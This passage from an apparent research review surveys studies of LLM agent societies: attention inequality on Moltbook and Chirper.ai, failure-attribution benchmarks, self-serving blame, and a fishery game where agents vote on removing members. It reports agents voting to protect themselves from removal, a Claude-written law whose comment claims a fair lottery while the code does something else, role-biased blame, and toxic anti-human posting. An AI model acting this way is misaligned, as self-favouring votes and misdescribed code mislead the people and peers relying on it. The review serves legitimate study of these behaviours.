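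In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) ran a similar experiment with four later models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. Each newcomer saw a random sample of 10 or 50 members. When the prompt gave only link counts, all four models came close to simply picking the most connected members, a steeper preference than μ = 1. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert acknowledge that the models may have used the count because they had no other information. When the prompt also gave each member's politics, religion, age or gender, the models put less weight on popularity and favored members similar to the newcomer. Political and religious labels divided the networks most.

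A model may also link to friends of its friends, a tendency called triadic closure. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) found this tendency in most of the models it tested. Triadic closure can leave a newcomer outside a tightly connected group even if no member has rejected it.

Visible popularity can also make agents' choices more unequal when the options are not peers. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose among songs, either independently or after seeing how often others had recommended each one. In the version with the stronger social signal, choices became more unequal in all 13 models. On average, the increase was larger than in people for models that don't reason before answering and smaller than in people for models that do.

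### Does attention go to the most capable agents?

Concentrated attention can be useful when one agent is much better at the task and its peers should consult it more. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested this with networks of 100 agents that answered questions or debated. When one agent messaged another, the recipient decided how much further communication and reasoning to devote to the exchange. The paper defined an agent type's influence as the amount of communication it sent divided by the amount it received.

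When the types differed only in their underlying model, agents with the stronger model usually had more influence. Assigned roles could reverse this. Agents told to act as "Explainers" had more influence than "Verifiers" running on the same model, and this was generally true even when the Verifiers ran on a stronger one. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect.

Some of the gap may come from the way influence was measured. Explaining involves sending information and verifying involves reading what others have sent, so a high ratio of sent to received communication is partly to be expected from the Explainer role. The software also selected which agents met, favoring whichever type already had more communication. Part of the preferential attachment therefore came from the software's rules, although the agents decided how much weight to give each exchange.

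The imbalance affected results. Reducing the weight of messages from Explainers to Verifiers modestly increased the share of correct answers when the more prominent agents were less reliable, but a similar reduction made the answers worse when those agents were more reliable.

### Attention on Moltbook

Outside such experiments, researchers have studied Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They usually measure its inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all members have the same amount) to 1 (one member has everything). *Form Without Function* (2026) reports a Gini of 0.935 for karma, the score that agents get from votes, and 0.779 for posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports 0.839 for activity.

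Some agents get more attention partly because they post more. An agent that writes a hundred times as many posts as its peers will collect more replies even if each post gets an average response. Other accounts draw attention with very few posts. *MoltGraph* (2026) lists an account called Ronin that drew 1,693 comments on seven posts. Ronin is linked to Moltbook's creator, which may explain its prominence.

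To test whether these patterns are stronger than chance would produce, researchers compare the real network with randomized versions. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. They then shuffled who replied to whom, while keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing connections. This comparison can show whether agents cluster more than chance predicts, but not whether some are more popular than chance predicts, because each agent has as many incoming connections in the shuffled networks as in the real one.

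Comparisons with human platforms have problems too. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts the discussion threads each member appeared in and reports a Gini of 0.863 for Moltbook, 0.205 for Reddit and 0.100 for the programming forum Stack Overflow. The average Moltbook agent appeared in about 21 threads, and the average Stack Overflow user in 1.13. If everyone appears at least once and the average is 1.13, the Gini cannot exceed about 0.11, however unevenly those appearances are distributed. In email from the company Enron, where the average person had about seven exchanges, the Gini was 0.727, much closer to Moltbook's.

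It is also unclear how much of Moltbook's activity came from agents acting on their own. People could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to separate autonomous agents from those influenced by humans. The software behind many of the agents activates them every few hours, so regular gaps between posts suggest that an agent is running by itself, and irregular gaps suggest that someone is prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by humans. The test is indirect, since an agent that is free to skip a turn will also post irregularly.

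Li also found that four accounts, apparently run together, had written 32% of the comments, almost all of them on one day. When Lu and colleagues removed accounts that showed signs of coordination, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.863 to 0.781. So coordinated accounts don't explain most of the inequality, but this filter would miss a person writing through an ordinary agent.

Li found that only about 1% of commenting links on Moltbook went both ways, compared with 20% to 30% of links in typical human networks. About 86% of first contacts between two agents happened when one commented on a new post with few votes. Agents seem to have mostly replied to whatever the feed showed them, which could make some accounts very prominent even if no agent had a lasting interest in them.

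### Similarity and toxic posts on Chirper.ai

Agents on Chirper.ai, a social network resembling X, had more control over whom they interacted with. Each agent starts with a written personality, keeps a memory of what it has done, and repeatedly chooses actions such as posting, searching, replying or following another agent. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analyzed 7 million posts and interactions by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Agents returned 42.8% of follows, about as often as people do. Following is a more lasting choice than commenting, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Moltbook's 1%.

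To measure homophily, Hashemi and Macy used a language model to turn each post into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged each agent's lists and calculated how similar the averages were for each pair of agents. Agents in the same community were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different communities.

Agents might have become similar only after they connected, so Hashemi and Macy also compared the accounts an agent followed with those it did not, month by month. The followed accounts were 1.91 times as similar to the agent as the others. Hashemi and Macy describe this as a greater tendency to follow similar agents, but the figure is a ratio of similarities, not of the likelihood of being followed. The formula also sets no date limit on the posts in each agent's average, so the result may include some convergence that happened after agents connected. An agent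 that searches for posts about cats will also mostly find agents that post about cats, whatever kind of peers it prefers.

The evidence for social influence is that the similarity between connected agents increased about sixfold over a year, including among 4,805 agents that had no backstory to make them alike. Agents' posts also drifted away from their backstories. Hashemi and Macy call this consistent with influence but don't claim that influence caused it. Posts across the platform became easier to identify as machine-written, so all agents may have been drifting toward a common style. Tracking unconnected pairs over the same period would help to separate the two explanations.

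About 31% of the agents posted something that an automated classifier rated as toxic. As in human networks, most of the toxic material came from many moderately toxic accounts rather than a few extreme ones. But toxic agents were less segregated in whom they followed than toxic people were. Hashemi and Macy measured how strongly toxic accounts connected with each other on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete separation from the rest. The agents scored 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When only accounts with at least four toxic posts counted as toxic, the agents' score rose to 0.100 and the human scores rose to 0.200 and 0.228.

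Toxic accounts got slightly more engagement overall. For 80% of them, toxic posts did a little worse than their other posts, but for the remaining 20%, toxic posts did far better, so some agents had an audience for hostility.

Humans in general were a major theme of the toxic posts, and the main hashtag was #KillAllHumans. Only 91 agents used it, compared with 1,833 who used #AIRights. Many agents were consistently positive about humans, and many were consistently negative. This hostility is not targeting, because it doesn't single out any agent in the group. The study analyzed who posted toxic material, what it was about and how much engagement it drew, but not whether a few agents received most of the toxic replies.

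### Do the same pairs form again?

A platform like Chirper.ai runs only once, so if two agents there interact mostly with each other, nobody can tell whether something about them drew them together or they happened to meet early. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same world ten times in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Its fifty agents all used Qwen3.5-122B and had fixed personalities but no assigned goal. They could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats.

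In every run, agents contacted many others at first and then narrowed to a few. Each hour, a pair in ordinary contact had a 56.5% chance of falling silent, and a silent pair had a 1.4% chance of resuming contact. A few pairs stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row, and these pairs had a more than 80% chance of continuing each hour.

Some of the same pairs formed in several runs. Fifty agents can form 1,225 different pairs, so if 20 pairs formed at random in each run, two runs would share a pair only about one time in three. The actual overlap was greater than expected by chance. Sociable agents could produce some overlap by having many partners, so Alisch and colleagues also compared the results with random pairings that kept each agent's number of sustained partners the same. The overlap exceeded this stricter baseline in the main setup, but not when they changed the model or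 the set of personalities.

Similarity in personality did little to predict which pairs lasted, whereas Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found strong homophily. This may be because agents choosing from a list of labeled strangers rely on the labels, while agents in conversation have much more to respond to. The tone of the first two hours was a better predictor. Pairs whose emotional expression was both similar and unusually strong were 1.24 times as likely as average to last. But tone did not improve predictions that already included how much the pair talked once in contact.

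The software may also have helped keep pairs talking. A notification prompts an agent to check its messages, so each reply makes another more likely. Two agents can therefore keep up a long exchange without either having any special interest in the other.

### Does a group settle on a shared enemy?

*Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) studied hostile ties directly. According to social balance theory, from sociology, relationships settle into patterns in which a friend's friend is a friend and an enemy's enemy is a friend. In a group of three agents, either all three are friends or two are friends who share an enemy. A looser version of the theory also allows all three to be enemies.

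Each agent started with a positive or negative tie to each of the other two. Cisneros-Velarde ran all 64 possible starting patterns ten times each. In each of ten rounds, every agent saw the current ties and updated its own. The agents had no history or tasks, only statements about who liked whom. The prompts described the ties as relationships, appraisals or opinions, and also varied which ties the agents had to compare.

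Outcomes depended heavily on the model and the wording. Llama 3 70B reached a balanced pattern in anywhere from 19% to 100% of runs. When the two Llama 3 models reached balance, they overwhelmingly ended with everyone friendly. Mistral reached balance in fewer than a quarter of runs in every setting, and ended with three mutual enemies more often than the Llama models did.

Llama 3 70B agents sometimes ended up with a shared enemy in a setting where they updated their opinions of a peer by comparing whom they and the peer liked. Only 18.75% of the runs reached balance, and these were spread about evenly over four patterns, three of which have two agents against one. About 14% of all runs therefore ended with a shared enemy, compared with 5% of the starting patterns. Even when three Llama 3 70B agents started in balance, at least one tie had changed after ten rounds in more than half of the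 runs.

In groups of six and ten, all three models could still reach balance, and in many settings the two smaller models did so more often than Llama 3 70B. However, balance in a larger group is poor evidence of exclusion, because a split of five agents against five satisfies the theory as well as nine against one.

Agents also tended to be friendly in *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups*, a preliminary study of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. In seven simulated games, the groups of agents were more cohesive than the human groups, judging by their text. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents left to themselves will turn against a peer.

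### How little is known about fixation

None of this work shows an agent repeatedly returning to the same peer without cause. The sustained pairs that Alisch and colleagues found come closest, but both agents took part, and each reply gave the other something to answer. *MoltGraph* found a small group of agents on Moltbook that repeatedly revisited the same targets. But Moltbook has coordinated and human-directed accounts, so the repetition may not have originated with the agents.

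A direct test would count how often an agent contacts a peer that has not written to it, has no special role and has done nothing unusual. The experimenter would then swap the agents' names and rerun the group from the same start. If the agent switched to whichever peer now had the old name, the cause would be a preference for the name, like the one De Marzo and colleagues found, but if it kept contacting the same peer, there would have to be another explanation.

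People who run small group chats of agents sometimes describe hierarchies, in which one agent takes charge and another gets ignored. These anecdotes typically describe a single run, often without a full log, and people are more likely to share a chat in which something dramatic happened. Researchers can use them to decide what to test, but not to determine how often hierarchies form or whether the same agent would be ignored in another run.

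## Whom do agents blame when a shared task fails?

When a shared task fails, one agent may well have caused the failure, so singling it out may be fair. But language models are still unreliable at identifying which agent was at fault. Some of their mistakes also fall disproportionately on particular agents. In one experiment, agents blamed the first member of a chain almost every time, regardless of who was at fault.

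### Why the source of a failure is hard to find

Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a group of agents searching for the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. Code correctly returns Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and other agents carry the mistake into the final answer.

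Every agent that repeats "Quincy" is wrong, but only the first one introduced the error. Later steps inherit the mistake and can look more faulty than the step that made it, a problem that *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls "downstream contamination". An agent near the end of a pipeline may therefore look worse than it deserves.

The definition also requires guesswork, because a judge who calls step 7 decisive must decide that the group would have succeeded if step 7 had gone right. More than one answer can be defensible, and some benchmarks accept several for the same run.

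Causing a failure is also different from deserving blame for it. An agent that passes on a wrong figure it couldn't check contributes to the failure, but a fair judge would not blame it. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on distinctions like this in stories about people. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose the target, and the platoon leader picks a building with workers inside. The platoon leader knows the workers are there, but the general doesn't. The models' judgments of responsibility and blame agreed only partly with those of two psychology experts, though larger models agreed more.

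### How well models find the culprit

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in which annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy they reported was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The simplest method, "all at once", gives a model the whole log and asks it to identify the culprit. Their method, DeFA, first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. The ranges cover the three models.

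| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% |

Newer models given the whole log are hardly better at finding the exact step than the best method of 2025. They usually get within a few steps of it, and nearly all of DeFA's advantage comes from closing that remaining gap. Missing by even one step can put the blame on the wrong agent, because the neighboring step may belong to a different one. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reported accuracy in finding the step that was 36.59% and 13.51% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest rival tested on each of the benchmark's two parts.

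Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replayed successful runs and injected an error at a certain point, so they know where each failure began. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA found the exact step in up to 80.3%. Deng and colleagues scored agent accuracy on 89 of those runs, and DeFA found the responsible agent in up to 85.4% of them.

Injected errors can leave traces, however. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of one system in this benchmark, an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the injected error. A judge could therefore find the error 99.7% of the time by picking the last step that contains any reasoning, without reading the reasoning itself. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% and made almost no use of this pattern. Models that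 Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the log contained more reasoning after the error. High scores from judges trained on such data are therefore weak evidence of how they would do on ordinary failures. DeFA prompts a model without training it on the answers, so it is probably less exposed to this problem.

A scoring method can also hide false accusations. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent, using the Aegis benchmark, where the task is to identify all the faulty agents in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the rule 49.2%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted as correct, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule 1.5%. The stricter measure is therefore needed to study whether agents blame innocent peers, but it doesn't show whether the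 mistakes are spread evenly or fall repeatedly on the same agent.

### A chain that blames its first step

The experiment in Arslan's *Audit Without Verification* (2026) can show this difference. Six agents each run one step of a simulated supply chain: raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution intake and retail intake. Each agent completes its step and files a report. If it notices a problem, it raises an alarm, describes the problem and names the step where it suspects the fault began.

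Arslan planted a single fault in each faulty run, equally often at each of steps 1 to 5. Step 6 never had a fault because no agent came after it to notice one. The fault was either an inconsistency, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier figures, or the omission of a required record. Every faulty run had a matching run without the fault. All six agents in a chain ran on the same model, either GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, and each model received 345,600 requests.

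When the fault was an omission, GPT-4.1 Mini agents blamed step 1 in 95% of episodes, although it was the true source of only about one fault in five. Arslan also calculated how much information the accusations gave about the fault's true position. Identifying one of five equally likely positions takes about 2.3 bits. The GPT-4.1 Mini agents' accusations provided 0.046 bits, and the Claude agents' provided 0.715.

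The agents never read each other's reports. The software passed along only the growing paperwork, which contained the fault and a standard note that each step was complete. So accusations could not have spread from one agent to the next, as they can in a group chat like the AI Village's. If several agents in a chain blamed step 1, each did so separately, but their agreement is still weak evidence because they all ran on the same model and shared its tendencies.

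### Were the agents protecting themselves?

Arslan tested and rejected two explanations for the pattern of blame. The first was that agents avoid blaming their own company. The raw figures seemed to support this in runs where each of the six steps belonged to a different company. GPT-4.1 Mini agents correctly identified the source of the fault in 6.1% of cases when it lay with their own company and in 37.2% when it lay elsewhere. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 18.5% and 63.8%.

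But when each company owns one step, an agent whose company is at fault is always the agent at the faulty step. The fault appears in the material that reaches it, so it looks for a cause earlier in the chain. Arslan checked this with runs in which one company owned the whole chain, which left no company boundary to protect. The accuracy of agents one step after the fault still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where the fault was. At matching positions, chains split among three companies gave nearly the same results as chains with one owner, so the apparent self-protection was an effect of position.

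The second explanation was that agents blame whichever role the missing document suggests. If a quality-control sign-off is missing, for example, an agent might blame the quality inspector. Arslan chose the missing document at random, independently of the fault's position, so that the effects of the two could be separated. The type of document made little difference to whom GPT-4.1 Mini agents blamed. They blamed step 1 in 97% of cases when the missing document was a quality-control sign-off, 96% when it was a material certificate, and 88% when it was a final release check.

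That leaves the cause unknown. Agents could leave the suspected origin blank, but they did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of the alarms they raised. When they could not tell where a record went missing, they may have named the first step by default. Renumbering the steps, or giving the first position to a different role, would help to test this.

### An auditor that passes the blame on

After each run, a separate model acting as auditor tried to identify where the fault began. The main auditor was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It read either the full raw documentation or the agents' reports and the paperwork from the start of the run.

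| Model running the chain | Correct from the reports | Correct from the raw documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2% | 63.3% |

In 95% of episodes, the auditor given the reports named a step that at least one agent had named. This did little harm in the Claude chains, where the agents' suspicions were often right. In the GPT chains, no agent had named the true origin in 59.5% of episodes. In those episodes, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the raw documents. With the reports, it did worse than random guessing among the five possible steps, which would have been right 20% of the time.

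Arslan also gave the auditor fault-free runs, with a prompt saying there might or might not be a defect. In 7,996 runs where every agent stayed silent, the auditor accused nobody. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT runs and 62.6% of the Claude runs. The Claude figure comes from only 281 runs, because Claude agents rarely raised false alarms, but it is higher than the 40.4% of Claude runs with a real fault in which the auditor named anyone.

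The auditor's own instructions could also produce accusations. An earlier prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, and with that prompt the auditor accepted the false claim in 62.3% and 83.3% of the silent, fault-free runs. Arslan discarded those results as a measure of the auditor's judgment, but they show that a leading question can lead to false blame. An operator who asks "which agent caused this?" may be given an agent's name even if no agent caused the failure.

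### What happens without the suspected origin

The reports and the raw documents differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what misled the auditor. Arslan therefore deleted only the line "Suspected origin: step N" from the reports. In the table, a suggestion counts as correct if at least one agent in the chain had named the true origin.

| Chain and suggestion | Auditor correct with the line | Auditor correct without it | Change in points |
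|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, correct | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, correct | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

The deletion helps when the agents are wrong and hurts when they are right. Its overall effect depends on how often each happens:

*net change = share of wrong suggestions × gain when wrong − share of correct suggestions × loss when correct*

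The net change from the deletion is about +18.6 points for the GPT chains (0.595 × 41.2 − 0.405 × 14.7) and about +0.7 points for the Claude chains (0.272 × 26.7 − 0.728 × 9.0). The net change is positive when the suggestions are wrong in more than about 26% of cases for the GPT chains and 25% for the Claude chains. The Claude agents were wrong in 27.2% of cases, only slightly above that threshold, so the deletion made almost no difference to them.

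The result for the Claude chains matches Arslan's overall totals, in which accuracy rose from 63.2% to 63.5%. For the GPT chains, the totals rose from 26.0% to 35.5%, and this 9.5-point gain is about half what the formula predicts. Weighting the rates in the table by the same shares gives about 31% with the line and 49% without it, so both totals are lower than the table implies, especially the one without the line. The totals may cover a different set of episodes, but Arslan doesn't explain the gap. Deleting the line clearly helped the GPT chains, though the size of the net benefit is uncertain.

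Arslan considered whether the auditor had found the answer elsewhere in the reports, since an agent might name the faulty step in its free-text description. Excluding episodes where this happened left the gain in the GPT chains at 41.2 points. In the Claude chains, the gain fell from 26.7 to 20.1 points, so some of the recovery there may have come from the descriptions.

Wrong suggestions also misled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when they served as auditors, and deleting the line improved their accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 points. GPT-5 did no better than the much smaller Qwen model at resisting the GPT chains' false suggestions, finding the true origin in 5.0% of cases with the line and 28.1% without it. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted false suggestions better, especially with the Claude chains, where it was right in 46.0% of cases even with the wrong suggestion present.

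Arslan then repeated the experiment with a software toolchain in which six vendors handled intake, building, testing, code analysis, security scanning and release. When the suggestions were wrong, deleting the line raised accuracy by 47.7 points in the GPT chains and 61.1 points in the Claude chains. When they were correct, accuracy changed by −1.7 and +4.0 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The deletion therefore did no clear harm in this setting, perhaps because the documents contained enough evidence for the auditor to find the fault on its own. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an operator can withhold the conclusions from the auditor and still show them to others who need them.

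These results call for some caution. Arslan originally tested whether telling agents that responsibility is shared makes them worse at reporting problems as the number of companies grows, and found no such effect. The deletion experiment was an exploratory follow-up, although Arslan fixed the plan for the software version before collecting its data. Both settings are synthetic, and the chain models are small. Five of the seven other inexpensive models Arslan screened raised too few alarms to be usable, including three that never raised one in 300 attempts.

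### Judging one's own failure and someone else's

An agent's position explained its apparent self-protection in Arslan's chains, but in other settings an agent's role can affect whom it blames. Actor-observer asymmetry is social psychologists' term for the tendency to blame one's own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on their faults. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models for it in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. In their opening example, a program times out, and the agent that wrote it blames the server while the agent that reviews it blames the code.

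Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures with no clear culprit. Half involved a human and an agent, and half involved an agent that planned a task and another that carried it out. Each model judged every failure twice from the same record, once as the agent that had acted and once as an outside auditor. Each time, it had to choose between an internal fault and an external cause. The table gives the number of cases, out of 100, in which the answer changed with the role. In the usual direction, the model blamed an external cause when it was the actor and blamed the agent when it was the auditor.

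| Model | Two agents, usual direction | Two agents, reverse | Human and agent, usual direction | Human and agent, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 10 | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 3 | 29 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 25 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

In failures between two agents, changes of answer in the usual direction outnumbered changes in the opposite direction by 13 to 26 cases. Inconsistency alone would have produced about as many changes in each direction, so the role itself was shifting the blame. This could matter when a whole group discusses a failure. If five agents judge an ambiguous mistake by one of them, four are observers, so the asymmetry would tilt the count against the agent that did the work, even if all five ran on the same model.

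Whether the other party is a human or an agent may also matter. In failures involving a human, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of 100 cases and never blamed an external cause in both. In failures between two agents, it blamed the agent in both roles in only 42 cases. This resembles the finding by Wang and colleagues that agents stopped favoring their own group when the outsiders were human. But the human and agent cases are only loosely comparable, because the two halves of the benchmark contain different failures. A cleaner test would change only whether the prompt described the other party as a human or an agent.

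Because these failures have no correct answer, they can show that verdicts are inconsistent but not which verdict is right. Li and colleagues therefore ran further tests on financial questions and database queries, in which one stage retrieved evidence and the next produced an answer. A failure was the answering agent's fault if the evidence was complete, and otherwise had an external cause. QwQ-32B changed its verdict with its role in 18.1% of the financial cases and 26.9% of the database cases. The prompts in these tests described the executor as defensive and the observer as critical, so part of the effect may come from the model following the prompt.

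Adding a second, opposed viewpoint did not make the verdicts more accurate. Qwen3-4B correctly identified the cause of the financial failures in 51.2% of cases with one viewpoint and 50.0% with two. After Li and colleagues trained it to state one side's explanation, check it against the evidence and then reconcile the two, accuracy rose to 71.2%, and the share of cases showing the usual asymmetry fell from 22.7% to 5.4%.

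### Credit and blame between partners

An agent can also be self-serving when it divides responsibility for an outcome it shares with a peer. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, gave pairs of agents a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine locations, and locations with larger rewards carried a higher chance of capture by a predator. The pair foraged at the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result. Each player then rated its own share of the credit or blame on a five-level scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all its own).

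All 800 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, with assigned personalities that made them cautious, neutral or bold. On average, agents claimed 0.031 more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. For people, the gap was 0.081, more than twice as large. The two groups also differed in which partner was self-serving:

| Player's choice | People: share of credit | People: share of blame | Agents: share of credit | Agents: share of blame |
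|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than the partner's | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Riskier than the partner's | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |

Among people, most of the gap between credit and blame came from the safer partner, who took nearly half the credit but less than a third of the blame. Safer agents took almost equal shares of both. Riskier agents excused themselves a little but still accepted more than half the blame. Adding the two partners' average shares of blame gives a rough idea of how well their accounts fit together. The total was about 92% for people, which left some blame unclaimed, and almost exactly 100% for agents.

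This doesn't necessarily make the agents fairer. They chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of rounds and never chose the top level. An agent that keeps answering "half each" will show little bias whatever happened. Li and colleagues allowed no middle answer, which may be one reason role made such a difference in their experiment. An evaluator who wants to detect biased blame should probably ask for both a forced choice and a graded answer.

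Agents' statements about responsibility also poorly predicted how willing they were to compromise with their partners. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences in choosing a location tended to be less self-serving about credit and blame. Among agents this link was weaker, and no longer detectable once Okada and colleagues accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. They tested only one model, so other agents may behave differently.

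## When do agents vote to remove one of their own?

Agents usually vote against removing a peer, at least if they can see who would be removed. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave groups of five agents a shared fishery and let them write their own laws. Over 120 runs, the groups proposed 464 laws that could remove members and passed only 13, even though the fishery could not feed everyone in a third of the runs.

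### A lake that feeds four

Each game lasted up to 12 rounds. Every agent needed 7 units of fish per round. An agent that caught less drew on its savings, and it left the game for good if these didn't cover the difference. The fish left in the lake then doubled, up to the lake's capacity:

*next stock = 2 × (stock − total catch), but never more than the capacity*

A full lake therefore sustains a catch of half its capacity. If it holds 100 units and the agents take 50, the remaining 50 double to 100.

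| Condition | Capacity | Sustainable catch at the end | Need of five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, the early surplus just covered the later shortfall. Under fatal scarcity, the lake ended up sustaining 28 units a round, enough for four agents at 7 units each. Unless the group had resources from elsewhere, at least one agent had to leave or starve.

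The agents wrote their laws as short Python programs, which could limit catches, move savings between members or remove a member. The software tried out each proposal on a copy of the game, then showed the voters a one-sentence summary and a preview of the immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". A law that won a majority ran again every round. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, and all five agents in a group ran on the same model.

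| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that had not yet taken effect | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Under fatal scarcity, only one of the 40 groups finished all 12 rounds without a member starving. A group that voted a member out could still count as a success by this measure. Rehm concludes that the groups failed at the vote, not for lack of ideas.

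But many of the rejected laws would have removed more agents than necessary to keep the lake healthy. Of the 118 laws that named victims under fatal scarcity, 91 would have removed at least two agents, and only one of these passed. Self-preservation explains only part of the opposition. Agents voted for their own removal 6% of the time, but even those who would have stayed voted in favor only 18% of the time.

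A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote the only law that passed. The law removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. This was also the group that finished without starvation. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had been there equally long, so the ranking left them in their original order and the first agent on the list survived.

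Agents almost never named a peer in a law. Of 701 removal laws, 689 described a condition or ranking and left the software to work out whom it applied to. These laws excluded agents without targeting individuals, though the list order shows that an impersonal rule can still lead to an arbitrary removal.

### What changes when the ballot names the victim

Agents often learned whom their own laws would remove only from the preview, and this changed their votes. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for removal laws it had written 85% of the time when the preview named a peer and 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent. Seven of the eight models favored themselves in this way.

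Rehm tested the effect of the preview using a law that Mistral Small 4 had written during a game. If the stock fell to a certain threshold, the law restricted everyone's catch and then removed any agent that had caught too little to survive. Rehm asked the models to vote on the law again in a fixed situation where one agent had caught 5 units and the others 7.

When the threshold was just above the current stock, the law took effect at once and the preview named the agent that had caught 5. When the threshold was 10, well below the current stock, the law had no immediate effect and the preview was empty. In a control version, the law raised the same agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent. The models cast about 2,400 votes on these versions and one other. The table shows the share of votes in favor.

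| When the law takes effect | It removes the agent | It helps the agent |
|---|---|---|
| At once, with the agent named | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| Later, with nobody named | 54.7% | 63.0% |

When the law took effect at once, support for it was about 52 percentage points lower if it removed an agent than if it helped the agent. The difference was only about 8 points when the law was deferred.

To test whether voters had missed that the deferred law would remove someone, Rehm replaced the one-sentence summary with the full source code, which plainly showed the line that deactivates an agent. Support for the deferred removal fell from 74.3% to 35.4%, and support for the immediate one from 12.3% to 4.2%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the deferred removal went from six times as popular as the immediate one to eight times. Support for the deferred harmless version also fell, from 80.8% to 45.2%,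 so showing the code did little to turn voters against removal in particular.

The code made so little difference because most voters already knew what the law did. The summary stated that the law would deactivate agents. Two thirds of voters mentioned removal in their written reasons without the code, and 80% did with it. Every Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B voter that mentioned the deferred removal still voted for it.

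A follow-up varied the name and the timing separately:

| | Takes effect at once | Takes effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Victim not named | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Victim named | 9.3% | 33.0% |

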